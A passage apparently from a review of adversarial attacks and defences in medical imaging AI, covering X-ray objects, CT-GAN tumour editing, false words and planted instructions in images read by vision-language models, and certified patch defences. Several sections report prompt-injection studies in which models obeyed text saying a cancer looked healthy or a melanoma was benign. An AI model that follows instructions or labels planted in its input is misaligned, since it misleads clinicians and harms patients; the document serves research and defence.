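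Radiographers position patients in a standard way, so an attacker could predict roughly where an object on the chest would appear. But patients differ in size, and they breathe and shift, and the luggage attack lost much of its effect when the objects moved slightly. Staff also routinely ask patients to remove jewellery and other metal before a chest X-ray. Any metal they missed would appear as a sharp white shape in an image with far less clutter than that of a packed suitcase. Liu and colleagues point out that human inspectors make their attack hard to carry out even at an airport, and a radiographer standing next to the patient has a better view than those inspectors.

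A bag can go through a scanner any number of times, but every X-ray of a person adds to that person's radiation dose. This rules out tuning an object on a patient by trial and error, and it would be an ethical obstacle to research on volunteers. Researchers could instead put an artificial nodule in a chest phantom and X-ray the phantom with no object, with a plain metal object and with an optimised one, then run the images through several published networks. This experiment would be fairly cheap and would show whether the luggage result has any bearing on medicine.

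An object on the skin has a further disadvantage in CT, because the scanner combines views from many angles into cross-sections of the body. The object therefore appears at the skin and not on top of the lung. Dense metal can still cause streaks across a slice, but an attacker would have much less control over them than over a shadow on a plain X-ray.

### Side markers and chest drains

Objects not designed as attacks already influence chest X-ray models. Radiographers put a small metal letter in the picture to mark the left or right side, and hospitals use different styles. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a network could identify which of two hospital systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Maps of the regions the network relied on highlighted the corners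 of the picture, where these markers often are.

Knowing the hospital system helped predict pneumonia because 34.2% of the X-rays from one system showed it, compared with only 1.2% from the other. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from both systems reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital.

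The marker is thus an indirect shortcut, since it indicates the hospital, and the hospital predicts the diagnosis. This is weaker evidence than Nauta and colleagues had for stickers on the skin, because they pasted stickers into pictures of cancers and found that the answers changed. Markers are also only one of many clues to where an X-ray was taken, so swapping them might barely affect a network's output.

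A chest drain is more closely tied to one disease, pneumothorax. Doctors insert this tube to let out the air around a collapsed lung, so a patient with a drain has usually already been diagnosed. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a pneumothorax model trained on ChestX-ray14, the collection Finlayson and colleagues had used. Its AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from an alert.

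If the model relies on the drain itself, a piece of tubing taped to the chest might trigger a false alarm. Hiding a pneumothorax this way would require removing the drain, and an untreated patient doesn't have one. The comparison doesn't prove that the model relies on the drain, though, because patients with drains may also have larger collapses that are easier to see.

### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

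After the scan, the physical limits no longer apply. Anyone who can alter the stored file can make any part of the image lighter or darker, without having to get an object past a radiographer. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) presented software that automatically adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. In a penetration test, they also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network.

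The software uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. ("Adversarial" here refers to this competition, not to adversarial examples.) The program cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre. One network, the generator, fills the gap based on the surrounding tissue. The other, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish these fillings from real tissue, and its results are used to make the generator's fillings more realistic. Mirsky and colleagues trained one pair on large nodules, so that it always fills the gap with a likely cancer, and another on tissue with only tiny, harmless nodules. Finally, the program adds noise to match the scanner's and blends the cube back into the scan.

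The edited cube makes up roughly 0.02% of a lung scan's 157 million points, a far smaller share of the data than any patch described above.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them had been altered. The AI model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017 also analyzed the scans.

| Scans | Radiologists' readings | AI model |
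|---|---|---|
| 10 unaltered, no cancer | 30 of 30 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| 10 unaltered, with cancer | 29 of 30 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 reported cancer | 30 of 30 reported cancer |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 reported none | 26 of 30 reported none |

According to the paper's introduction, removals deceived radiologists 94% of the time, and the AI model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) repeats the claim about the model. The counts per patient are slightly lower, at 90% for the radiologists and 56 of 60 altered scans (93%) for the model. The difference doesn't change the conclusion, because the radiologists and the model were still nearly always right about the unaltered scans and wrong about the altered ones.

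Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise where the software had removed a nodule. The radiologists agreed that all of the added cancers needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. According to the introduction, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones, which would be 9 and 13 out of 15 readings. (The results section gives 70% and 90%.) The sample is too small for an exact rate, but the radiologists clearly found removals hard to spot. They recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected 5 of 23 unaltered locations. Warning staff may therefore help somewhat against added tumours but hardly at all against removed ones.

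The paper argues that including more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed so closely. Their agreement shows that the edits convinced these three, but specialists with 20 years' experience might have noticed more. The AI model is now old, but a newer one would not necessarily do better, because a more accurate model should also report a realistic tumour.

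### Why false anatomy is not an adversarial patch

An edited CT scan is an adversarial example in the broad sense, but the false anatomy is not an adversarial patch. An attacker computes a patch against a diagnostic model, but Mirsky and colleagues trained their generator without one, only to make tissue that looks real, so the attack needs neither access to the hospital's AI nor a surrogate that resembles it.

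Editing a CT scan also exploits a different weakness from placing an object in an X-ray. When a bright disc on a healthy chest X-ray causes a network to report a collapsed lung, the network misclassifies the image, and a radiologist would not make the same mistake. A model that reports a tumour added by CT-GAN correctly detects what the scan shows, but the scan has been falsified. Developers can try to train a model to ignore patches, but a model trained to ignore realistic tumours would miss real ones. Training also cannot recover a tumour that has been removed from the file.

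Some attacks fall between the two. In the 2026 study described earlier, an image generator redrew chest X-rays to fool a classifier, but the redrawn images sometimes changed clinicians' readings too, probably because the generator had altered the apparent anatomy.

Doctors usually order another scan when they find a large nodule, and a fake tumour would not appear on the second scan unless the attacker altered that one too. If the attacker instead erases a real tumour from the first scan, the edit gives doctors no reason to order another.

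## Written words and altered backgrounds in images read by vision-language models

Anyone who can edit an image file can also write words on the image. The classifiers described so far process a word as just another mark, but vision-language models, which work with both images and text, can read it. In tests in April 2026, adding one small word that contradicted the biopsy cut the accuracy of three leading models on skin images from about 60% to almost zero. A different attack, published the same month, makes faint changes to the background of a scan instead of adding readable text.

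### From pixels to a written answer

Most vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Another layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, so the language model receives the squares of the picture and the words of the question in one sequence.

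It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

π(y | I, x) = π(y₁ | I, x) · π(y₂ | I, x, y₁) · π(y₃ | I, x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here I is the image, x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the image, the question and the answer tokens so far. The model computes this probability using attention, a set of weights that determine how much each square and each word contributes. A square that shows the word "benign" can influence the diagnosis much as the same word in the question would.

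Many image encoders learn from pictures paired with captions. In CLIP, the best-known example, training brings each picture's vector close to its caption's vector. The caption of a shop sign photograph often repeats the words on the sign, which is probably one way these encoders learn to read.

*Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) tested how text affects encoders by writing false diagnoses faintly on photographs of skin lesions and recording how each image's vector moved. The study scored how much more closely the movement pointed towards the meaning of the written phrase than towards unrelated phrases of similar length, with 0 meaning no preference. BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder, scored 0.37 for the false diagnoses and 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, for neutral text of the same size, contrast and position. Blurring and compression moved the vectors almost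 as far as the false diagnoses did, but in no particular diagnostic direction. The meaning of the words therefore mattered, and covering part of the skin did not explain the effect.

The false text also changed the models' answers. Two open models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cancers and on harmless or precancerous lesions) fell from 74.1% on the unaltered photographs to 38.4% with the false text. Blur and compression lowered it only to 66.2%. Paul and colleagues tested the neutral text only on the encoders, so its effect on answers is less certain.

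A text overlay is local and reusable, like a universal patch, but the attacker doesn't have to compute it and needs neither access to the model's internals nor a surrogate model. The text can name any diagnosis, unlike the stickers and ink that mislead skin classifiers or the purple dots that influenced a multimodal model. Cleaning the training data is also a less attractive remedy, because developers usually want a model that can read.

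A model's ability to read words in images may depend on its training images. *Dyslexify* (2025) compared a CLIP model for X-rays with one for skin lesions and found that written words were easier to detect in the X-ray model's internal activity. The paper suggests that this model learned to read from the many X-rays that carry an "R" or similar marker.

### Instructions written into cancer images

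Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used instructions instead of labels. A prompt injection is text that someone slips into a model's input and that the model acts on as if the user had written it. The team collected 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photography. They asked several models to describe the images, and added an instruction to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. They put the instruction next to the question, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before. A doctor then checked whether each answer mentioned the cancer.

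| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The right-hand column combines all three methods, so it doesn't show how well text inside the image worked alone. Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment also can't show whether an instruction would make a model report a tumour in a healthy organ. The doctor counted an answer as harmless if it included a statement that the model was leaving out the disease because of the instruction.

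Faint or tiny writing that a person would hardly notice misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as much as large, clear writing did. But for the Claude models, making the text faint reduced the share of missed cancers, from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% of cancers with no instruction, so it probably couldn't read the faint text.

Clusmann and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards. This cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not protect those three either. They ran all these tests between June and September 2024, on models that are now old.

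### One word against the biopsy

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested newer models with a simpler attack. They used 52 magnified skin images from the ISIC archive, half moles and half invasive melanomas, all with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. They added a small word to one corner of each image, "malign" if the lesion was benign and "benign" if it was malignant. In a separate test, they left the image unchanged and put the same word in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the pixels.

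They submitted every version three times to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through the models' public websites. Each percentage is the share of 156 answers that were correct.

| Model | No added word | Word in the image | Word in the metadata | Word in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

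Because there are only two possible answers, a model that was just confused by the word would still be right about half the time. A model that is always wrong must be following the word. On 19 to 22 of the 52 images, depending on the model, most of the three answers were wrong even without the word, so the word only matched an existing mistake. The other 30 to 33 images are a better test of the word's effect, and on every one of them the majority answer was right without the word and wrong with it.

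Before any attack, the models were barely better than guessing on a sample that included many atypical moles. Gemini classified almost everything as benign and missed 22 of the 26 melanomas.

Güler and colleagues chose each word knowing the biopsy result, and they describe the test as a worst case. Someone who didn't know the diagnosis could still write "benign" on every image. If the models followed the word as reliably as they did in the experiment, they would miss nearly all the melanomas and get all the moles right, giving an accuracy of about 50%. Claude would miss 16 melanomas it had otherwise caught, GPT-5.4 would miss 10 and Gemini 4. These numbers are a better guide to the harm from such an attack than the fall in accuracy to zero, which depends on putting a false word on every image.

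The word also made the answers more repeatable. The models gave inconsistent answers to the same image in 15% to 25% of cases without the word and in 0% to 1.9% with it. Their stated confidence rose or barely changed. GPT-5.4's average rose from 72.1 to 77.7 out of 100 with the word in the image, and the largest drop in any test was 2.8 points, for Claude with the word in the metadata. A user who checked a diagnosis by asking again would therefore find the false answer more convincing than one given without the word.

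Little else in the answers would have warned the user. The models also had to give seven other details, such as the size of the lesion and the patient's age, and their average accuracy on these fell only from 45.9% to 44.3%. The prompt required answers even to questions that are impossible to answer from a picture, such as whether the patient's family had a history of melanoma, and the models gave them. The required format also had no place to note that the word did not match the lesion.

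The metadata result is surprising because the image itself was unchanged. The text must have reached the models some other way, though the study doesn't establish how each website handles metadata. The result suggests that the problem lies less in how these models process images than in how much weight they give to written information. Software that scans images for visible words would also miss the metadata version of the attack, which worked just as well.

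### Deceived, or trusting a label?

A doctor who saw "benign" written on an image might reasonably assume that a colleague had added it after seeing the biopsy results. A model that relies on the word in the same way is making a sensible inference from false information, which is a different error from misreading the lesion.

Suppose that labels are right 95% of the time, that a reader is right 60% of the time from the image alone, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether a lesion is benign or malignant, either the label is right and the reader wrong (0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38) or the reader is right and the label wrong (0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03). The label is right in about 93% of these disagreements, so the reader would do better to follow it. If the reader is right 99% of the time, the label is right in only 16% of disagreements. The models in the skin experiment were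 right about 60% of the time, so following the label would have been a good policy if labels were usually right.

Güler and colleagues didn't test a correct word or a neutral one. If a correct word raised accuracy to nearly 100%, it would confirm that the models copy whatever diagnosis is written on the image. A neutral word would show whether text in the corner affects accuracy even when it doesn't name a diagnosis.

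*A pen mark is all you need*, by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, had already compared correct and false labels on microscope slides, using three models from 2024. Five German pathology departments found pen marks on 18.1% of their slides, and about two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text. The researchers made three versions of each of 42 slides, one with a correct handwritten label, one with a false label and one with no label. The models had to give the stage of a bowel cancer, count the lymph nodes containing cancer, or identify a mutation in thyroid cancer.

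With correct labels, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right 100% of the time and GPT-4o 84%. With false labels, all three scored 0%. Without labels, the models' average accuracy was 52%, 31% and 64% on the three tasks, so in most cases the false labels were overriding weak predictions. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in identifying the thyroid mutation fell from 93% without a label to 0% with a false one. That drop is hard to explain as sensible deference to the label under uncertainty, although the task used only 15 slides.

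Even an indirect hint could change the models' answers. Without a logo, the models named the right organ on slides of ovarian and prostate cancer 18% to 43% of the time. When the team added the logo of an invented ovarian or prostate cancer centre, accuracy rose to between 90% and 100% if the logo matched the slide and fell to between 0% and 9% if it didn't.

The best way to distinguish trust from deception is to keep the label the same and change how much the model should trust it. Clusmann and colleagues told the models to look only at the tissue because labels and watermarks could be misleading. With false labels or logos, this instruction raised accuracy from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o stayed at 0%. A reader who had simply trusted the labels would have stopped after this warning, so these models either could not ignore the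 text or did not follow the instruction, and either would be a fault in a clinic.

Repeating the test on newer models would show whether this is still true. A stronger version would tell the model that the labels were assigned at random, and would also ask for a diagnosis before showing any label. If the diagnosis was right without the label and wrong with it, the model could evidently identify the disease from the image, and the label changed its answer.

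### Tests on surgical video

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) directly compared an older and a newer version of the same model. They tested four models in February 2026 on 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. Their overlays looked like a status line from medical software, stating, for example, that it had detected no bleeding.

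| Model | Accuracy without overlay | Overlay in the first frame only | Overlay throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 16% |

False overlays misled Gemini 2.5 Pro less often than its predecessor, and its answers sometimes noted that the overlay didn't fit the video. Two months later, in the test by Güler and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched the false word on every skin image. The two tasks are very different, so this needn't mean that the newer model is worse. Bleeding is usually obvious, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it in every clip without an overlay and in 77% with a false one. Melanomas are much harder to tell from atypical moles. The effect of a false overlay may therefore depend on how clear the evidence in the picture is, as the calculation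 about labels would predict. Testing one model on easy and hard images with the same overlay would show whether it does.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before giving a verdict. The false status line also made these intermediate answers worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on them fell from 100% to between 73% and 90%. The researchers conclude that the text disrupts the models' perception. A model may instead read the status line first and then write observations to fit it, and the written steps alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Reasoning in steps did not reliably help. Under attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy on bleeding from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%, with only ten clips in each test.

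Extra software that examines the same image can worsen the errors caused by false text. Paul and colleagues gave their two open models a tool that finds similar past cases. With false text on the photographs, balanced accuracy was 38.4% for the models alone, 27.0% when the tool searched with the whole image, and 24.7% when it first cropped to the lesion. The text also influenced the tool's encoder, so the tool returned cases that supported the false diagnosis. A separate text detector flagged 83% of the altered test images and about 5% of clean ones, but it would not detect an attack without readable text.

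### Faint changes outside the lesion

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) designed MedFocusLeak, the attack in *When Background Matters*, to change a model's diagnosis while leaving the diseased part of the image untouched. A language model first changes a few important words in the correct findings, such as "left" to "right". The attack then writes this false report on a blank white image and refines the result to make a target.

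Next, another network outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis. The program picks the ten largest squares that fit in the remaining background and changes only the pixels inside them, each by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels (ε = 16/255). Over 300 steps, it adjusts these pixels so that four surrogate CLIP encoders produce similar embeddings for random crops of the scan and crops of the target. The attack tries to make an encoder represent the background as it would a page with the false report on it, while a person still sees background.

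A second term in the objective is meant to draw attention to the altered squares:

L_attn = log(A_fg) − log(A_bg)

The attention term is log(A_fg / A_bg), where A_fg is the total attention on the diagnostic region and A_bg is the total on the altered background. If these start at 0.8 and 0.2, the term is log 4, or about 1.39, and if the attack reverses them, it becomes −1.39. The program minimises this term together with the one that measures resemblance to the target. The paper takes the attention weights from layers that combine image and text, but the only surrogates it lists are CLIP models, which process the two separately, so it is unclear which network supplied the weights.

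Like LatAtk's faint changes inside the lesion, the altered squares are a local perturbation and not an adversarial patch.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the attack on six models with 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, mammograms and skin images. GPT-4 compared each model's answers before and after the attack and scored from 0 to 1 how far the diagnosis had changed in a plausible way. The combined score is this score multiplied by the similarity between the original and attacked images, which was about 0.85. The paper describes the combined score as a geometric mean, but its figures match a simple product. The approximate values in the table are the combined scores divided by 0.85.

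| Model attacked | Change in diagnosis, as scored by GPT-4 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | about 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 0.48 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | about 0.40 | 0.34 |

GPT-5's 0.48 is an average score, not the share of patients it misdiagnosed. Under the scoring instructions, 0.7 and above means a successful attack, and 0.4 to 0.6 means a change that is ambiguous, very minor or possibly just a rewording. An average in that range could come from many doubtful changes or from a mixture of complete successes and failures. GPT-4 also compared two answers from the same model, rather than comparing an answer with the true diagnosis, so a change from one wrong diagnosis to another could score highly. Language models often word their answers differently from one attempt to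 the next, and the study gives no score for two answers to the same unaltered image, which would show how much of the 0.48 the attack caused.

A few figures need caution for other reasons. The paper says the attack nearly doubled the best earlier method's combined score on GPT-5, from 0.225 to 0.408, but its results list 0.33 for an earlier method. It also labels its ultrasound results for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision "predicted" without explaining whether anyone measured them.

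Removing the attention term lowered the GPT-4 score from 0.74 to 0.55 for Qwen, from 0.46 to 0.27 for Gemini and from 0.39 to 0.30 for MedVLM-R1. The term made the attack stronger, but the test measured only the target models' answers, so it is less clear that the term worked by moving their attention.

In the reported tests, the attacker changed only the image and left the user's question the same. The paper calls the attack multimodal, allows the attacker to alter the image "and/or prompt", and concludes that the method perturbs both. But in the tests it describes, each model received the same prompt with the original image and with the altered one. The text the attack edits is the false report used to build the target.

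The changes were sometimes visible. Three medical interns gave the altered images an average quality rating of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the image was still readable, and 5 meant the image was indistinguishable from the original. When changes were limited to 4 brightness levels, close to the limit of about 5 that Finlayson and colleagues used, the GPT-4 scores fell to 0.43 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.25 for MedVLM-R1.

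### One pattern for all images

MedFocusLeak computes new changes for every scan, and a study from November 2026 found that a universal pattern is much harder to make. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, a method that needs only a model's written answers. HardPatch divides a picture into 49 squares, blanks out each in turn and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. It then puts noise in up to four of the most sensitive squares and improves the noise by trial and error.

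The choice of squares made a large difference. In one test on BLIP-2, the similarity between the model's answers and the attacker's target text was 0.86 when the method chose squares by sensitivity and 0.71 when it filled them in random order. This helps explain why a universal attack, which uses the same altered squares on every picture, is difficult. When Ai and colleagues tried one, it needed more queries and was less successful because the sensitive areas varied from picture to picture.

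They used general images and mostly older open models, so the size of the difference may not carry over to medicine. Clinics take many images in standard positions, so the sensitive areas of two chest X-rays may overlap more than those of two holiday photographs. Brown and colleagues also made universal patches that worked well, but they tested them against simpler classifiers and had full access to the classifiers' internals. An attacker may not need to compute a universal pattern for a model that can read, since the same written word can work on many images.

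## Models designed to withstand patches

A certified defence proves, for a given image, that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's prediction. On everyday photographs, the best of these methods now lose almost no accuracy when no patch is present. They prevent any small region from determining the prediction on its own. This is a drawback in medicine, where a small region often contains the only sign of disease.

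Researchers turned to proofs of robustness, which cover even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, after simpler defences failed. Local Gradients Smoothing, which damps sharp detail in suspicious areas of an image, was for a time the leading practical defence. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that Chiang and colleagues then broke it, cutting its accuracy on ImageNet to 14%.

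### Voting by narrow bands

Levine and Feizi's method, derandomised smoothing, classifies an image one vertical band at a time. It keeps the pixels in one band, replaces the rest with a value that means "no information", and has the network classify the result. It then moves the band one pixel to the right and repeats this until a band has started at every column. Bands that run off the right edge continue at the left, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 bands. Each band's classification is a vote, and the method outputs the class with the most votes.

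Earlier smoothing methods classified a random sample of altered images, so their guarantees held only with high probability. Because there are only 224 bands, the program can classify all of them, which makes the guarantee exact and explains the name.

A patch can affect only the bands that overlap it. If the patch is m pixels wide and each band is s pixels wide, that is m + s − 1 bands. In the worst case, every affected band takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two votes per band. The prediction is therefore safe if

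lead > 2(m + s − 1)

With bands 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, and the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes. (At exactly 100 the attacker could force a tie, and the outcome would depend on which label comes first in the list.)

Suppose the vote is 165 to 59, a lead of 106. Even if the patch switches all 50 bands to the runner-up, the original winner still wins by 115 to 109. With a vote of 160 to 64, the lead is only 96, and the original winner would lose by 110 to 114 in the worst case. The second image may still be safe, since an attacker would have to switch nearly all 50 bands and perhaps no pattern can do that, but the method can't guarantee it.

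The proof holds regardless of the patch's contents, its position or what the attacker knows. It does not show that the prediction is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the prediction is both correct and certified.

Each band in the example contains only 8.5% of the image, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's model classified 44.6% of photographs correctly and certified 13.9% against a patch of 42 × 42 pixels. It did better on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where it classified 83.8% correctly and certified 57.6% against a patch of 5 × 5 pixels.

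### How a small lesion loses the vote

The formula that limits a patch's influence also applies to a lesion. A lesion 32 pixels wide appears in at most 50 bands, and the other 174 show healthy tissue. The table assumes a perfect network that votes "disease" whenever a band contains any part of the lesion and "healthy" otherwise.

| Width of lesion | Votes for disease | Votes for healthy | Result | Safe from a 32-pixel patch |
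|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 50 | 174 | healthy (wrong) | yes |
| 80 pixels | 98 | 126 | healthy (wrong) | no |
| 100 pixels | 118 | 106 | disease | no |
| 150 pixels | 168 | 56 | disease | yes |

The first row is the most troubling because the network classifies every band correctly, yet the patient gets the wrong answer, and the lead of 124 votes proves that no 32-pixel patch could change it. A lesion must be at least 95 pixels wide to win the vote and at least 145 pixels wide, about 65% of the image's width, for that result to be certified.

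The shape of a finding also affects how many bands contain it. The thin rim of air in a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) may run mostly up and down, so few vertical bands would contain it. Horizontal bands would work better, because a rim 150 pixels tall would appear in 168 of them. That would be enough for a certificate if the network could recognise the rim from such a thin slice.

No method, even one with a better voting rule, can certify a healthy scan against 32-pixel patches and also recognise a lesion that fits inside a 32-pixel square and leaves no trace outside it. A patch may contain any pixels, including a picture of the lesion, so it can turn the healthy scan into an otherwise identical scan with the lesion. If no patch can change the answer "healthy" on the first scan, the model must also answer "healthy" on the second.

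### Lower thresholds and other replies

One response is to require fewer votes for disease than a majority. If 51 votes were enough, a perfect network would recognise any lesion at least 33 pixels wide and certify any at least 83 pixels wide, compared with 95 and 145 pixels under majority voting. It could also still certify healthy scans, because a patch adds at most 50 votes. But if the network misclassified even one healthy band as diseased, a patch could supply the other 50 votes and cause a false alarm.

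A developer who worried only about missed disease could go further and flag a patient if even one band voted for disease. No 32-pixel patch could then hide a lesion 33 pixels wide, since at least one of its 51 bands would escape. But this rule would cause false alarms even without an attack. If the network misread 1% of healthy bands, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 89% of healthy patients. Neighbouring bands overlap and tend to produce the same errors, so the real figure would be lower, but probably still too high for a screening programme.

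Another approach is to let the classifier abstain on bands that contain nothing informative. Levine and Feizi included this option, and in their validation tests it raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference (58.1% against 57.4%). They suggest this is because many bands of a digit image are entirely black, while a band of a photograph always contains something. A band of healthy lung is more like a band of a photograph. Even if developers trained a network to abstain on healthy tissue, a 32-pixel lesion would produce a lead of only 50 votes to none, and a certificate requires a lead of more than 100.

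Disease often shows in more than one place. Diabetic haemorrhages may be scattered across the retina, and an enlarged heart fills much of a chest X-ray. Voting across image regions should therefore work better for these conditions than for a single small nodule.

However, training on bands could encourage shortcuts. Each band has the label of the whole image, so 174 of the 224 bands from a scan with a 32-pixel lesion are labelled "disease" but show none of the lesion. The network can reduce its loss on these bands only by finding another clue, which might be a real change in the surrounding tissue but could just as easily be a sticker, a ruler or a hospital's side marker. Developers would need to check band-trained models for shortcuts with particular care.

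### Hiding the patch with masks

Masking tries to cover the patch while keeping most of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a set of square masks that are large enough and close enough together for at least one to completely cover any patch of the assumed size.

The program first classifies the image under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and classifies the image again with that mask and each mask in the set applied together. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, the program returns it. Otherwise it discards that answer and tries the next one. If no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer.

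The certificate requires the model to classify the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does and an attacker then adds a patch, at least one first-round mask covers the patch and gives the right answer, so the first-round answers can't be unanimously wrong. Adding a second mask can't change that right answer, so the program will accept it if it is in the minority. A wrong minority answer can come only from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. One of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right answer, and because the answers no longer all agree, the program discards the wrong one.

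Xiang and colleagues could use any standard network because the classifier still receives most of the picture. The table gives their ImageNet results for a vision transformer and for derandomised smoothing. With no defence, the transformer classified 84.8% of photographs correctly.

| Area of patch | Derandomised smoothing, correct without attack | Derandomised smoothing, certified | PatchCleanser, correct without attack | PatchCleanser, certified |
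|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.4% | 17.7% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 44.4% | 11.2% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The full version took about 0.67 seconds per image, compared with 0.017 seconds for the undefended network. That delay would hardly matter for most medical scans, though it might make the defense too slow to use in a car.

### Masks and small lesions

In these tests, a patch covering 2% of the image is 32 pixels wide, and PatchCleanser's standard set of 36 masks uses squares 64 pixels wide. The masks can cover any patch of that size, so they can also cover any 32-pixel lesion. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally lower for photographs of small objects, and noted that a patch could hide such an object completely.

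Masking could also cause a diagnostic model to give wrong answers on images that nobody has attacked. A network might rely only on one small lesion in a scan. Most masks leave the lesion visible, so most answers are "disease". A mask that covers the lesion gives "healthy", and adding any second mask doesn't change that answer because the lesion is already hidden. The minority answer therefore passes the test, and the program treats the lesion as a patch and returns "healthy".

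This failure mostly doesn't occur on ImageNet because ImageNet has no label for "nothing here". When a mask hides the only object in a photograph, the network still has to pick one of 1,000 labels, and its pick is likely to vary with the second mask. A medical model could default to "healthy" every time. The fact that PatchCleanser barely reduces accuracy on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how it would affect a model that looks for nodules.

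Xiang and colleagues also improved their results by training the network on images with two random 128 × 128 pixel squares blanked out. On scans, those squares would often hide the lesion while the label still indicated disease, which would encourage the network to learn shortcuts, as training on bands does.

Using masks only to flag suspicious scans may suit a hospital better. Minority Reports, an earlier method that Xiang and colleagues also tested, raises an alert when the model's answers on masked versions of an image disagree, and leaves the decision to someone else. This is a serious limitation for a self-driving car, but a clinic usually has a person who can look at the scan. A small lesion would also set off the alert, which would rightly send the scan to a radiologist. The alert wouldn't help if the patch completely covered the only lesion, because every masked version would then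 look healthy.

All these guarantees depend on the assumed patch size. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) notes that PatchGuard, another certified method, gives no protection against patches even slightly larger than the size it was set up for. Assuming a larger patch is safer but hides more anatomy. The discs that Finlayson and colleagues put on medical images were about 90 pixels across. To cover them, PatchCleanser would need masks 112 pixels wide. Each mask would hide a quarter of the image, and any lesion up to 90 pixels wide would be hidden by at least one of them.

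### Newer certified methods

Later work has made masking faster and more widely applicable. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) needs only one round of masks, arranged so that several masks cover each possible patch position. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's on standard photograph collections.

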